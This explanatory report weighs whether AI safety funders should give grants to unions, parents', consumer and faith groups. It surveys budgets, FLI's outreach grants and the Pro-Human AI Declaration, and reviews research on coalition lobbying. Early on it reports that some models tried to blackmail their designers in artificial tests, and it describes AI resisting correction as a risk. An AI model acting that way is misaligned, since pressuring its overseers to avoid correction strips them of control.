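# Should AI safety funders finance labor, AI ethics, child-safety and consumer groups?

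## What is being proposed, and who would pay whom?

The proposal is that the small number of wealthy donors who pay for most of the work on preventing AI catastrophes should give money to unions, parents' groups, consumer advocates, churches and civil rights organisations. Many of the donors want laws that would bind the companies building the most powerful AI systems, and such laws need more political support than researchers and policy analysts can supply by themselves. The groups have members and local standing, and many of them also want rules for AI, usually for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe.

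An *AI safety funder* is a donor or foundation whose AI giving mainly aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. An *allied constituency* is an organised group that has its own main concern (workers, parents, consumers, religious believers, civil rights) but shares some policy aims with AI safety groups. A *cross-movement grant* is a grant from a funder devoted to one cause to a group devoted to another.

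Catastrophic harm here means something like mass death, or people permanently losing control over AI systems. It could come from misuse, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, or from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and resist correction. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, pointed to early signs of both: OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's own "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse, and other models had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests.

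The argument for seeking laws as well as funding research starts with competition. A company that delays a product for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, and a rule covering every developer reduces that disadvantage. One way to get such a rule is an *insider strategy*, which means working through experts, lobbyists and bargains with industry, with little popular organising. Cross-movement grants belong to the other tradition, which tries to pass laws by organising enough people who want them.

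### The funders and their budgets

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, chooses grants on behalf of donors. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, from malaria to farm animals, with more than $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects more than $1 billion for 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone, according to the programme head in its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). The biggest grants go to research: $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for work on alignment (making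 AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field, puts the money Longview directed in 2025 at $60 million and its likely 2026 total at $350 million, a guess made by doubling the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. Longview also runs its own fund for this work. Its *Frontier AI Fund* page reports that the fund had paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations by September 2025, for advocacy and communications as well as research.

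Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype, gives away his own fortune. He counted $51 million in grants for 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*. Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of evaluators recommend grants to him. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts the fund's 2025 round at $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally of the 89 recipients, classes 86 percent of that money as AI funding. The fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Both rounds had a "Fairness Track", which in 2026 invited proposals for using AI to empower people who have little power. This small track is about as close as any of these donors comes to a standing budget for causes adjacent to AI safety. Its evaluators recommended $1.8 million in 2025, less than the $2 million to $4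 million the organisers had expected.

The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and makes grants, and it has already paid some union and parents' groups. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, according to its *Finances* page. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who has no role in its decisions. He made an unconditional gift in 2021, when the institute's revenue reached $549.5 million, up from under half a million the year before, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile. Tallinn has a seat on the institute's five-member board. The institute refuses money from AI companies, which matters when it approaches a union. But one donor supplied 99 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to its audited *Financial Statements*, which also show $45.2 million from the Lightcone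 Foundation, a related body whose board includes the institute's executive director.

These sums can't simply be added together, because some count commitments and others count payments, and one funder's grant can become another's income. But they show how quickly earlier comparisons have gone out of date. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. The 2026 forecasts in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, including double counting. If climate giving has not changed, it is now between five and eight times as large.

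AI safety funders may get more money. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, as the Associated Press reported in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At the listing valuation, the 5 percent is worth $75 billion. If a fund of that size paid out 5 percent a year, roughly the legal minimum for an American private foundation, it would spend $3.75 billion annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add something like $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, once both Anthropic and OpenAI have listed, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Many of Anthropic's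 founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours AI safety among other causes, as The New Indian Express noted in *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so a good part of the money could go to AI safety.

Money is no longer these funders' scarcest resource. Coefficient's AI programme says staff time is the main limit on its work, and a grant to a union may take more of that time than a grant to a laboratory, because few AI safety grantmakers know how unions work. The source of the new money also makes cross-movement grants awkward. A union funded by an Anthropic founder would be taking money from someone who owns part of the industry whose products its members may be bargaining over.

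### The possible recipients

Unions want a say over how employers use AI. They seek limits on electronic monitoring and automated discipline, notice before employers introduce new systems, and protection against replacement. In 2023 the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions won contract terms restricting the studios' use of AI, and in 2025 California's labor federation sponsored three state bills to limit AI surveillance. Both examples come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers’ Backs* (2025), an opinion article by the heads of two foundations that already fund such work, the James Irvine Foundation and the Omidyar Network. They also point out that only one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and that most of the jobs under threat are in sectors without unions.

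An *AI ethics group* works mainly on present harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance and labor abuse. These groups ask for audits of the systems that screen job applicants or tenants, limits on facial recognition, and better conditions for the people who label training data. Civil rights organisations share much of this agenda. AI ethics groups depend heavily on foundations and have their own funders. Ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years to a programme called Humanity AI (Almeida, 2026, *Humanity AI 500M Foundation Coalition Launches*).

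Child-safety groups, some led by bereaved parents, focus on companion chatbots for minors, sexual images made with AI, and the right to sue when a product contributes to a child's death. Most rely on donations and grants. Consumer groups want disclosure, protection from fraud and unfair pricing, and liability for defective products. Their finances vary. Consumer Reports, the best known in the United States, earns much of its income from subscribers to its product tests. Faith groups tend to talk about human dignity, family life, the value of work, and the use of machines in war. Congregations fund them, but that money mostly pays for worship and charity and seldom pays anyone to follow technology bills.

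These groups' goals partly overlap with those of AI safety. Requiring companies to report serious incidents helps a regulator whether the incident involves a suicidal teenager or a stolen model. Protection for whistleblowers and liability for harm also serve several of these groups. So does resisting *preemption*, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, because the states are where unions, parents and AI safety groups could each hope to make gains. But requiring a human driver in every truck would not address the risk of a model helping someone design a pathogen.

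A grant affects a group differently if the group has its own income. AI safety grants for policy work are mostly modest. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year, typically for one or two years. The average recipient got about $386,000 in Tallinn's 2025 round and about $617,000 from Longview's fund.

American unions commonly charge dues of about 1 to 2 percent of pay. A union with 200,000 members who each earn $50,000 and pay 1.5 percent would collect $750 per member, or $150 million a year. A grant of $200,000 would be about a tenth of one percent of that, and a grant of $2 million would be just over 1 percent. For an advocacy group with a budget of $1 million, grants in the same range would equal between a fifth of its budget and twice its budget.

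So a large union could turn down an AI safety funder, or fall out with one, with little financial harm, while a small parents' group might have to lay off staff. But the union is a little less independent than its total budget suggests. Dues go first to bargaining, handling members' grievances and recruiting, and perhaps only one or two people at headquarters work on AI at all. For their work, $300,000 a year would be a lot of money.

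### Four ways of working together

Arguments about "funding allies" often run together four arrangements that carry quite different risks.

*Cooperation without money* covers joint letters, shared drafts of a bill, and agreements about who will testify on what. It takes staff time from each side, and either can withdraw. An AI safety group can already do all of this with a union without involving a funder.

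*Paying for joint work* means funding something both sides use, such as a poll, a conference or a coalition coordinator, without adding to their ordinary budgets. Labor-minded foundations already do this. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Irvine, Ford and Freedom Together foundations and the Omidyar Network jointly paid for a California meeting of nearly 300 people from unions, community groups and technology companies on protecting workers from AI.

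*Paying for an ally's own AI work* goes further. The funder might pay a union to hire an analyst who studies AI bills, with the union deciding what the analyst recommends. This is usually done through a *project grant*, which is money tied to a specified piece of work. For example, with support from Omidyar and Ford, the Model Alliance, a nonprofit for fashion workers, helped pass a New York law that gives models control over digital replicas of themselves. An AI safety funder would have to accept that its grant might produce a similar law, which helps the people it protects but doesn't address catastrophic risks.

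*General support* is money the recipient may spend as it sees fit. A union could spend it on AI policy, a contract campaign or building repairs. Nearly all the grants in Tallinn's 2025 round took this form, but they went mostly to organisations that already shared his concern about AI, so he risked little by letting them decide how to spend the money. A funder who gives general support to an allied constituency, such as a union or parents' group, is betting that strengthening the group is good for AI safety even when it is working on something else.

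### The case and the objections

The case for cross-movement grants is that legislators listen to organised voters, whom allied constituencies have and AI safety groups mostly lack. On this argument, funders could use a small part of their budgets to pay for the staff these constituencies need to fight for a bill both sides want.

But the funder risks *dilution*, the loss of value to it when allies' demands displace or weaken its own priority in a law or campaign. For example, a bill might include strong rules on workplace monitoring and nothing on dangerous models. Opponents who find the grant can also accuse the coalition of *astroturfing*, which means presenting a campaign that an interested party organised and paid for as spontaneous public support. The accusation may do damage even if the ally held its view long before it received the money. The recipient faces a risk too, because a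 group that comes to need the money may drift toward the funder's concerns. Scholars call this *movement capture* when a funder uses a movement's need for money to redirect its agenda.

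## Which outside groups have AI safety funders already paid?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the fullest record of cross-movement grants. In early 2025 it offered up to $5 million for projects that would bring specific groups or the general public into the campaign for safer AI. It expected to pay between $100,000 and $500,000 per project and eventually funded 14, an average of about $357,000 each if it spent the full $5 million.

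Even the full $5 million would be less than a fifth of the $26.7 million that FLI gave away in 2025. FLI's giving had more than tripled from $7.3 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

In the programme's call for proposals, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that a handful of technology executives, policymakers and think tanks had kept the debate about advanced AI to themselves. It also argued that many lawmakers understood the risks but felt little pressure to act because they doubted that voters were worried. FLI hoped that organised groups would supply that pressure. It strongly preferred applicants with long experience of the group they wanted to reach, and projects run by professional organisers.

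### Unions, parents, artists and students

Two of the 14 projects concerned unions. For one of them, FLI paid Blueprint for Free Speech, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers, to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece, according to *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a copy of the programme listing on the grant-search service Granted AI. The unions were Ver.di and IG Metall, Germany's two largest, and GSEE and ADEDY, the Greek confederations for private-sector and public-sector workers. The grant went to Blueprint, which had worked with Ver.di before, so none of the four unions had to take money from an AI safety funder.

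Blueprint now runs what looks like an altered version of this project, with France in place of Greece. Blueprint for Free Speech's *WAVE* describes briefings for union leaders, training for works councils, and help for members who want to propose union resolutions on AI risks. Blueprint also plans to survey union members at the start of the project and again near the end, asking how common AI is at their workplaces, what risks they see and where they could report a problem. It intends to publish the findings.

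Blueprint describes ordinary workplace dangers. Software scores employees by their keystrokes and breaks. Recruitment systems may filter out people whose records suggest union membership. Employers have better data than the union in wage negotiations. None of these dangers is catastrophic, so Blueprint might disappoint an AI safety funder who wanted German metalworkers to campaign against runaway AI. But it also calls for safe, legal channels for workers who raise concerns about AI systems, and a law that protects someone who reports a rigged scheduling system could also protect someone who reports a dangerous model.

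The other union project used Talk to the City, software that sorts and summarises large numbers of written opinions. FLI had already given its developer, the AI Objectives Institute, $500,000 for the software and a second project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023). The developer was therefore probably the recipient in 2025 too. Unions would again have received a service rather than money for their own budgets.

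"Building Parent Power for AI Safety", a parents' project, proposed to investigate worries about children's use of AI, write safety resources, and press legislators and companies to act. The National Association of Voice Actors received money for a Global Creatives AI Summit on how AI affects artists' livelihoods. The Young People's Alliance Education Fund was to write a bipartisan, youth-led framework for AI and build a coalition around it. FLI also backed the Catalyst Project, which trains university students and workers in fields that AI is disrupting to organise their peers.

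FLI reached religious groups through two more projects. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked with AI and Faith on teaching materials for religious communities. The Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI Initiative set out to identify Buddhist organisations that might be interested in AI safety.

The Economic Security Project received a grant to challenge the dominance of large technology companies through policy fights and coalition building in Sacramento, California's capital. Of the American projects, this one came closest to paying an outside group to pursue its existing agenda.

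Not all the money went to allies. PauseAI US, which campaigns against building powerful AI until developers know how to keep it safe, received $200,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). Two other projects promoted warnings about superhuman AI or a moratorium on larger systems. Another supported talks on military AI between the United States, China and the European Union, and one paid for a hub on corporate accountability. The remaining eight projects, or nine with the Sacramento grant, were directed at a particular constituency.

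### The terms of the grants

Applicants could propose projects of up to three years, but FLI would initially award and pay only the first year's funding. Further payments depended on satisfactory progress. Suppose a parents' group won $450,000, split equally over three years. It could count on only $150,000, enough to hire an organiser or two but not to promise them a second year.

FLI warned that requests for general support were unlikely to succeed. It asked for a specific approach, a timeline and measurable goals. It capped overhead, such as rent and accounting, at 15 percent. Outside reviewers would assess the proposals in confidence. FLI expected to turn down very partisan projects, although it was willing to work with identifiable political constituencies.

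FLI was also unlikely to fund projects that dismissed the "enormous implications and risks" of increasingly powerful AI. Some members of AI ethics groups regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harms that are already happening. FLI would probably have rejected a proposal that argued this, but a group with other priorities could still qualify, as Blueprint's focus on workplace software suggests. It is harder to tell whether such terms change what recipients say or do.

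FLI does give general support, mostly to organisations with missions close to its own. In 2025 it gave $1.95 million in general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and policy on the risks of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). That grant equals nearly two fifths of the maximum budget for all 14 outreach projects.

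The Ford Foundation has funded a labor group the way FLI funds its own allies. In September 2025 it approved $250,000 in general support for the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation (Ford Foundation, *AFL-CIO Technology Institute*). Ford made the grant under the heading of fair economies, which a union federation's ordinary work already serves.

FLI planned to choose the recipients in June 2025, so the longer projects are still under way. Its descriptions of the 14 cover what the recipients proposed to do, but don't include figures for members recruited or opinions changed, or mention any law that a grantee helped to pass.

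### Churches and family groups

FLI later opened a separate call for religious projects, with applications due February 2, 2026. It offered $30,000 to $300,000 for up to three years, according to *Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges Posed by the AGI Race*, a notice on effectivealtruism.org. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.) Religious groups, universities and other nonprofits worldwide could apply to do research, run campaigns, organise congregations or hold events.

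The lower minimum suited a congregation or seminary that has no policy staff and could hardly spend $100,000 on AI. But applicants had to identify moral "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI, and show that the project could have an effect within a year. A church could choose its own red lines, but it couldn't use the money for an open-ended study that might conclude none were needed.

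FLI also made some grants outside these calls. The largest known of these to an allied constituency was $550,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, an American research organisation that works on marriage, parenting and child well-being. The grant was for its "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). This is more than any single project could expect from the $5 million programme.

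The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed initiative in Utah that brings people together to discuss the ethical and spiritual side of AI. It also lists grants for HITRECORD, a film and television company, to make programmes about AI, and for a reporting project called "Unmasking AI". FLI said publicly that it had no editorial control over that reporting. A funder could make a similar, simple promise to a union's policy department.

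### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Institute for Family Studies and FLI next appeared together in March 2026, as signatories of a joint statement on AI. FLI had organised a series of workshops to write the statement and then a meeting in New Orleans to ratify it. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported for The Verge that about 90 people came to a Marriott hotel there in early January. The organisers kept the guest list secret, so guests found out who else was coming only when they walked into the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and supporters of Donald Trump.

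Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, had personally invited participants, according to AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises*, a summary of The Verge's report. He had also spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. She couldn't attend but helped with the drafting, and she found that her union's proposals for AI in schools resembled FLI's. She said the two had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it."

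It is hard to tell how much of the text came from the guests. One version, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, has an opening marked "Draft Preamble by FLI". That is consistent with FLI bringing a draft and the coalition revising it, as with most joint statements.

FLI released the result on March 4. It contains 33 principles under five headings, according to FLI's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), though the newspaper Dawn counted 34. The principles are varied enough to have given each constituency a reason to sign. They include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives whose AI causes certain severe harms. Others concern concentrated power and the exploitation of children.

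The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 42 organisations, including FLI. The declaration's signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the parents' group Parents RISE!, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Individual supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Mike Kubzansky, the head of the Omidyar Network, a labor-minded funder, also endorsed it.

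At least four of the other 41 organisations have links to FLI's grants. The Institute for Family Studies and Organized Intelligence had both received money for their work. The Economic Security Project is also on the list, although the logo belongs to its sister organisation for political action. The fourth is PauseAI, whose American branch received the $200,000. A count of the Declaration's independent supporters should probably exclude these four.

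FLI's descriptions of its 2025 grants show no sign of a payment to the American Federation of Teachers or SAG-AFTRA, and both unions rely on their members' dues. Weingarten's account suggests that FLI won her over by talking to her about something her union already wanted. If the biggest unions will sign without being paid, funders have to justify grants by something other than signatures, such as the staff time it takes to follow a bill for months.

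A union that signs the principles also doesn't commit to spending anything when one of the 33 becomes a bill and the others do not. In a poll on the principles, 83 percent of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", but that is hard to disagree with, and the result doesn't show legislators whether voters would accept the drawbacks of a particular law.

FLI has meanwhile put more money into speaking to the public directly. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, well above the ceiling for its 14 outreach grants. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, was among those who spoke for the campaign, according to FLI's *FLI Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026). Advertising lets FLI choose the message, whereas a parents'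 group with a grant might choose a different one. But when the advertisements stop, no local organisation remains to call legislators. FLI has since held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, as the Future of Life Institute newsletter reported, and a Pro-Human AI Coalition followed in September 2026.

### Humans First

One of the guests in New Orleans was Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room* and a co-founder of Humans First, which tries to build a popular movement on AI safety from both the left and the right. The group hired people who could speak to each side. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate campaigner who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its work with the left, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, became director of conservative coalitions. Another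 member had been a key organiser in the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate campaign.

This is a different way to gain allies from funding an existing union or church. The new group starts with no members, but it can use the contacts and reputations of the people it employs. Those people can also change the group. Kremer became chair of Humans First in April 2026. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the group was nonpartisan when it recruited her earlier that year, and her new focus was a conservative coalition against AI companies. Spitfire News reported that the group's Florida tour covered four cities in its first week and that its state director there was a local Republican Party official.

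The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced the origins of Humans First to effective altruists, a connection that has already led to accusations that the campaign's conservative leaders are a front. But effective altruism has thousands of followers, and a founder's ties to it don't establish that a particular AI safety funder funded the campaign. Humans First is therefore weak evidence about grants, though it is good evidence about how to recruit across party lines.

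Humans in Control, a similarly named group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has been more open about where it looks for help. It announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum and invited readers to volunteer, donate or make introductions. It wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election, and its ultimate goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Donors run little risk of the group diluting that goal, since its founders chose it themselves. But unlike a union, which already has members, the group has to recruit them one by one.

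### Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn

The larger AI safety funders have no known programme like FLI's for unions, parents or churches. In mid-2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, listed grants under risks from advanced AI that included safety research at the University of Texas, a leadership training programme, and $1.6 million in general support for SeedAI, an AI policy group. These are conventional grants to researchers and policy specialists. The full list covers a decade and could include a payment to a union, but these few entries fit the pattern of its largest grants.

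The same list includes the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that FLI later paid to work with AI and Faith. Tallinn's 2025 round recommended $538,000 in general support for the AI Objectives Institute, which developed Talk to the City. Some of the money for reaching believers and workers has therefore gone to organisations that AI safety funders already knew. This way, a grantmaker doesn't have to learn how a union or a church federation works, but the think tank or laboratory gains the experience and contacts, and may keep them when the grant ends.

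In 2025, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges, which could suit allied groups better. An applicant could take some or all of its money as a pledge to match other people's donations, at rates such as one or three dollars for each dollar raised. Evaluators gave a boost to applicants who accepted this. A parents' group with many small donors could do well under such a rule, and would keep a source of income that did not depend on Tallinn.

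## Do broader coalitions win more often, and do their laws last?

The usual argument for alliances starts with the industry's money. By spring 2026 Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alexander McCoy of Humans First argues there that AI safety will never match such power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." He expects Congress to legislate on AI and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

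Advocates of broad coalitions also cite a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk (the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group surveyed. They conclude that AI safety groups have to campaign on it alongside more popular issues, such as jobs and children's safety. But if a union's members rank extinction last, its negotiators have little reason to insist on rules for dangerous models when they have to give something up. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks AI safety's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

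AI offers few test cases, though campaigners often cite the Senate's 2025 rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws. Political scientists have much more evidence from other policy areas.

Most lobbying fails, with or without allies. In *Lobbying and policy change*, Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that 60 percent of campaigns did not change policy, despite the millions of dollars behind them. Early studies by Mahoney and Baumgartner (2004) and Haider-Markel (2006) found that groups working in coalitions did no better than others, or did worse. Results were more favorable to coalitions once researchers began to look at who was in them.

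### Bills in Congress and California

In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) studied 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, using a nonprofit's records of which organisations publicly supported or opposed each one. He sorted the organisations into 430 industries and causes, counted how many of these were represented on each side, and subtracted the opponents' count from the supporters'. Three drug companies would add one to a side's count, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group would add three.

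He then checked whether a committee took up the bill, either by meeting to amend it or by sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get that far. Bills with unusually varied support were about 9 percentage points more likely to be taken up than bills with unusually uniform support, but the difference in variety between the two groups was large, at about 18 kinds of organisation. Bills with more supporters but no more variety were about 11 points less likely to be taken up, over a comparable range. Campaign contributions made almost no difference.

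Lorenz's coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much one more ally changes a bill's chances. Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of being taken up, and its supporters already outnumber its opponents. Adding a supporter of a new kind raises the chance to about 20.3 percent, while adding one of a kind the bill already has lowers it to about 19.8 percent. Adding a union, a parents' group, a church body, a consumer group and a civil rights organisation, each a new kind of supporter for the bill, would raise the chance to about 21.7 percent.

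That is a small return, although a signature may not cost much either. The estimate is an average over thousands of bills, and a union with members in every district may have more influence than the typical organisation. The estimate is less favourable to what AI safety funders usually do, because paying for a tenth AI policy group makes the list of supporters longer but no more varied.

Lorenz's LegBranch article *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* gives the 2017 tax cuts as an example. More organisations opposed the cuts than supported them, but the opponents came from a narrower range of interests, and the cuts passed. Republicans controlled Congress and wanted the cuts anyway, so the example adds little evidence that broader coalitions win more often.

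Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, found a much bigger difference in California. They looked at who wrote to committees in support of 1,914 bills that the state Assembly considered between 2001 and 2020, on matters that climate change affects, such as water, energy and farming. Their index rises with both the number of letters and the variety of the writers. To measure variety, they square each type of writer's share of the letters, add up the squares, and divide one by the total. If six of ten letters come from conventional energy organisations and the other four come from four other types, one each, the squares add up to 0.40, so the ten letters count as 2.5 types.

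Bills near the bottom of the index had about a 52 percent chance of getting through committee, and bills near the top had about 84 percent. But a bill at the bottom had no letters of support, so part of the gap reflects whether anyone cared about the bill. The index also combines the variety of supporters with their number. An energy-efficiency bill with 51 supporters, who counted as only 1.6 types, scored almost the same as a poultry bill with 23 supporters, who counted as 3.2. When Cohen and colleagues separated variety from the number of letters, the predicted chance of getting through committee ranged from 40 percent to over 99 percent. Letters alone are unlikely to have caused so large a difference.

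They also found that variety among the smaller groups made no difference once ten or more habitual lobbyists had written in support. Bills that attracted more lobbying in committee were more likely to die there, and those with 50 or more recorded instances of lobbying had almost no chance of surviving. The records don't show which side each lobbyist was on, but earlier research suggests that lobbying mostly protects the status quo. A bill to restrain the largest AI companies would probably attract a lot of lobbying.

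### When breadth doesn't help

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions got their way more often than uniform ones on issues that many advocates were lobbying on, but less often on issues that few were lobbying on. Coordinating different kinds of groups takes effort, and each group risks its reputation by appearing with the others. Junk argues that diversity is worth these drawbacks when policymakers fear a backlash against a decision with narrow support, which they have less reason to fear when few people are watching.

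The value of allies therefore depends on the proposal. A bill to license the most powerful AI models would draw heavy lobbying, and broad support could help it pass. A technical standard for protecting models from theft might attract only a dozen specialists. An insider strategy looks better for such a standard, and a funder who recruited churches and unions could slow it down.

Government agencies would decide much of the detail of any AI law, and a coalition's breadth seems to affect them a little differently. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influenced federal rules when their members agreed on a position and some of them could supply technical information. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured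 recommendations from coalitions that joined different kinds of organisations, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. An alliance of left and right like Humans First may therefore have more influence with elected politicians than with agency officials.

Dwidar's *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (2022) studies groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Their coalitions had more influence when they were diverse and well funded, but working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence for people who belong to several of these populations. Dwidar's thesis, *Power to the partner*, adds that advocates for minorities gained most from working with larger numbers of elite partners. A small parents' group might similarly gain from working with an AI safety organisation that has lawyers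 and engineers.

### Why allies might help

Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) gives two explanations for why broader coalitions might win more often, based on lobbying in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform. First, partners pool their resources. One group may know the committee's staff, while another can produce research or fill a hearing room. Second, when groups that normally disagree all support a measure, a legislator can take that as a signal that few constituents will be angry about it. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that busy staff rely on such signals because judging a coalition's credibility takes less effort than checking its claims.

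A coalition can have influence in these studies without winning. The 1996 law ended the federal guarantee of cash assistance to poor families, which most advocates for those families had wanted to keep. Even when their coalitions succeeded, they could at best limit the losses.

The evidence from Congress mostly favours the signalling explanation, in which committee chairs use the variety of a bill's supporters to guess whether it can pass. If that is right, variety should matter most when the guess is difficult and worth making, and Lorenz found roughly that. Variety was clearly linked to progress for majority-party bills and for bills under divided government, when no single party controls the White House and both chambers. The link was weak for most minority-party bills, which seldom advance whoever supports them. Larger and richer coalitions did no better, though they should have if pooled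 resources were the main reason.

This doesn't rule out the other explanation. Varied coalitions also have contacts with more legislators, and according to LegBranch, Lorenz counts that access among the reasons they succeed. Such contacts would be especially useful under divided government, when a bill needs votes from both parties. In the agencies, Dwidar's results on money and elite partners point towards resources as an explanation.

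Grants can buy resources, such as staff time to write detailed comments on a proposed rule, more easily than they can buy a signal to legislators. Paying a union to lend its name could even make its support less informative, since legislators learn more from an agreement when the parties gave something up to reach it.

Party loyalties also affect which allies are worth having. In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, the political scientist Jesse Crosson said that American interest groups increasingly side with one party and take positions outside their own fields to support their partisan allies. If a union, a civil rights group and a consumer group usually back the same party's bills, a legislator from the other party learns very little from their joint support. A conservative family organisation would then add more to the support for an AI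 bill than a second union would.

### Do groups join the likely winners?

All of these results are correlations, and they could appear even if breadth had no effect. Groups like to be on the winning side, so a popular bill with a powerful sponsor may attract endorsements from more kinds of organisations, and it may pass because of its popularity and its sponsor. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, suggest that groups may contribute more to a bipartisan coalition because they take bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition will succeed.

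The bias could also run the other way. Phinney found that diverse coalitions tend to form when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain and the two sides are closely matched. If advocates look for unusual allies mainly when winning looks difficult, broad coalitions will seem less effective than they are.

Lorenz deals with some of this. His estimates control for how many groups lobbied on a bill, how evenly they divided, how many legislators co-sponsored it, and whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party or sat on the committee. His sample is skewed because the nonprofit tracked bills that moved forward or made the news. Committees approved about 21 percent of those bills, against 7 percent of all bills. He argues that the skew probably makes his estimates too small. He also argues that a bill's progress would not keep attracting new kinds of organisations to the supporting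 side in particular. That seems too optimistic, because when a bill starts to move, many trade associations have a reason to ask for a helpful clause and then endorse the result.

Cohen and colleagues allow for lobbying, the sponsor's position, and recent droughts and disasters, which might prompt both letters and laws, but they have no measure of how popular each bill already was. Junk allows for how crowded an issue was, but advocates still chose which coalitions to join. Haeder and Yackee studied lobbying of the White House budget office over more than 1,500 regulations. They used a selection model, which estimates how cases enter a sample as well as what happens to them. This can correct for an unrepresentative set of regulations, but it doesn't estimate what the same lobbyists would have achieved alone. None of these researchers could assign allies at random.

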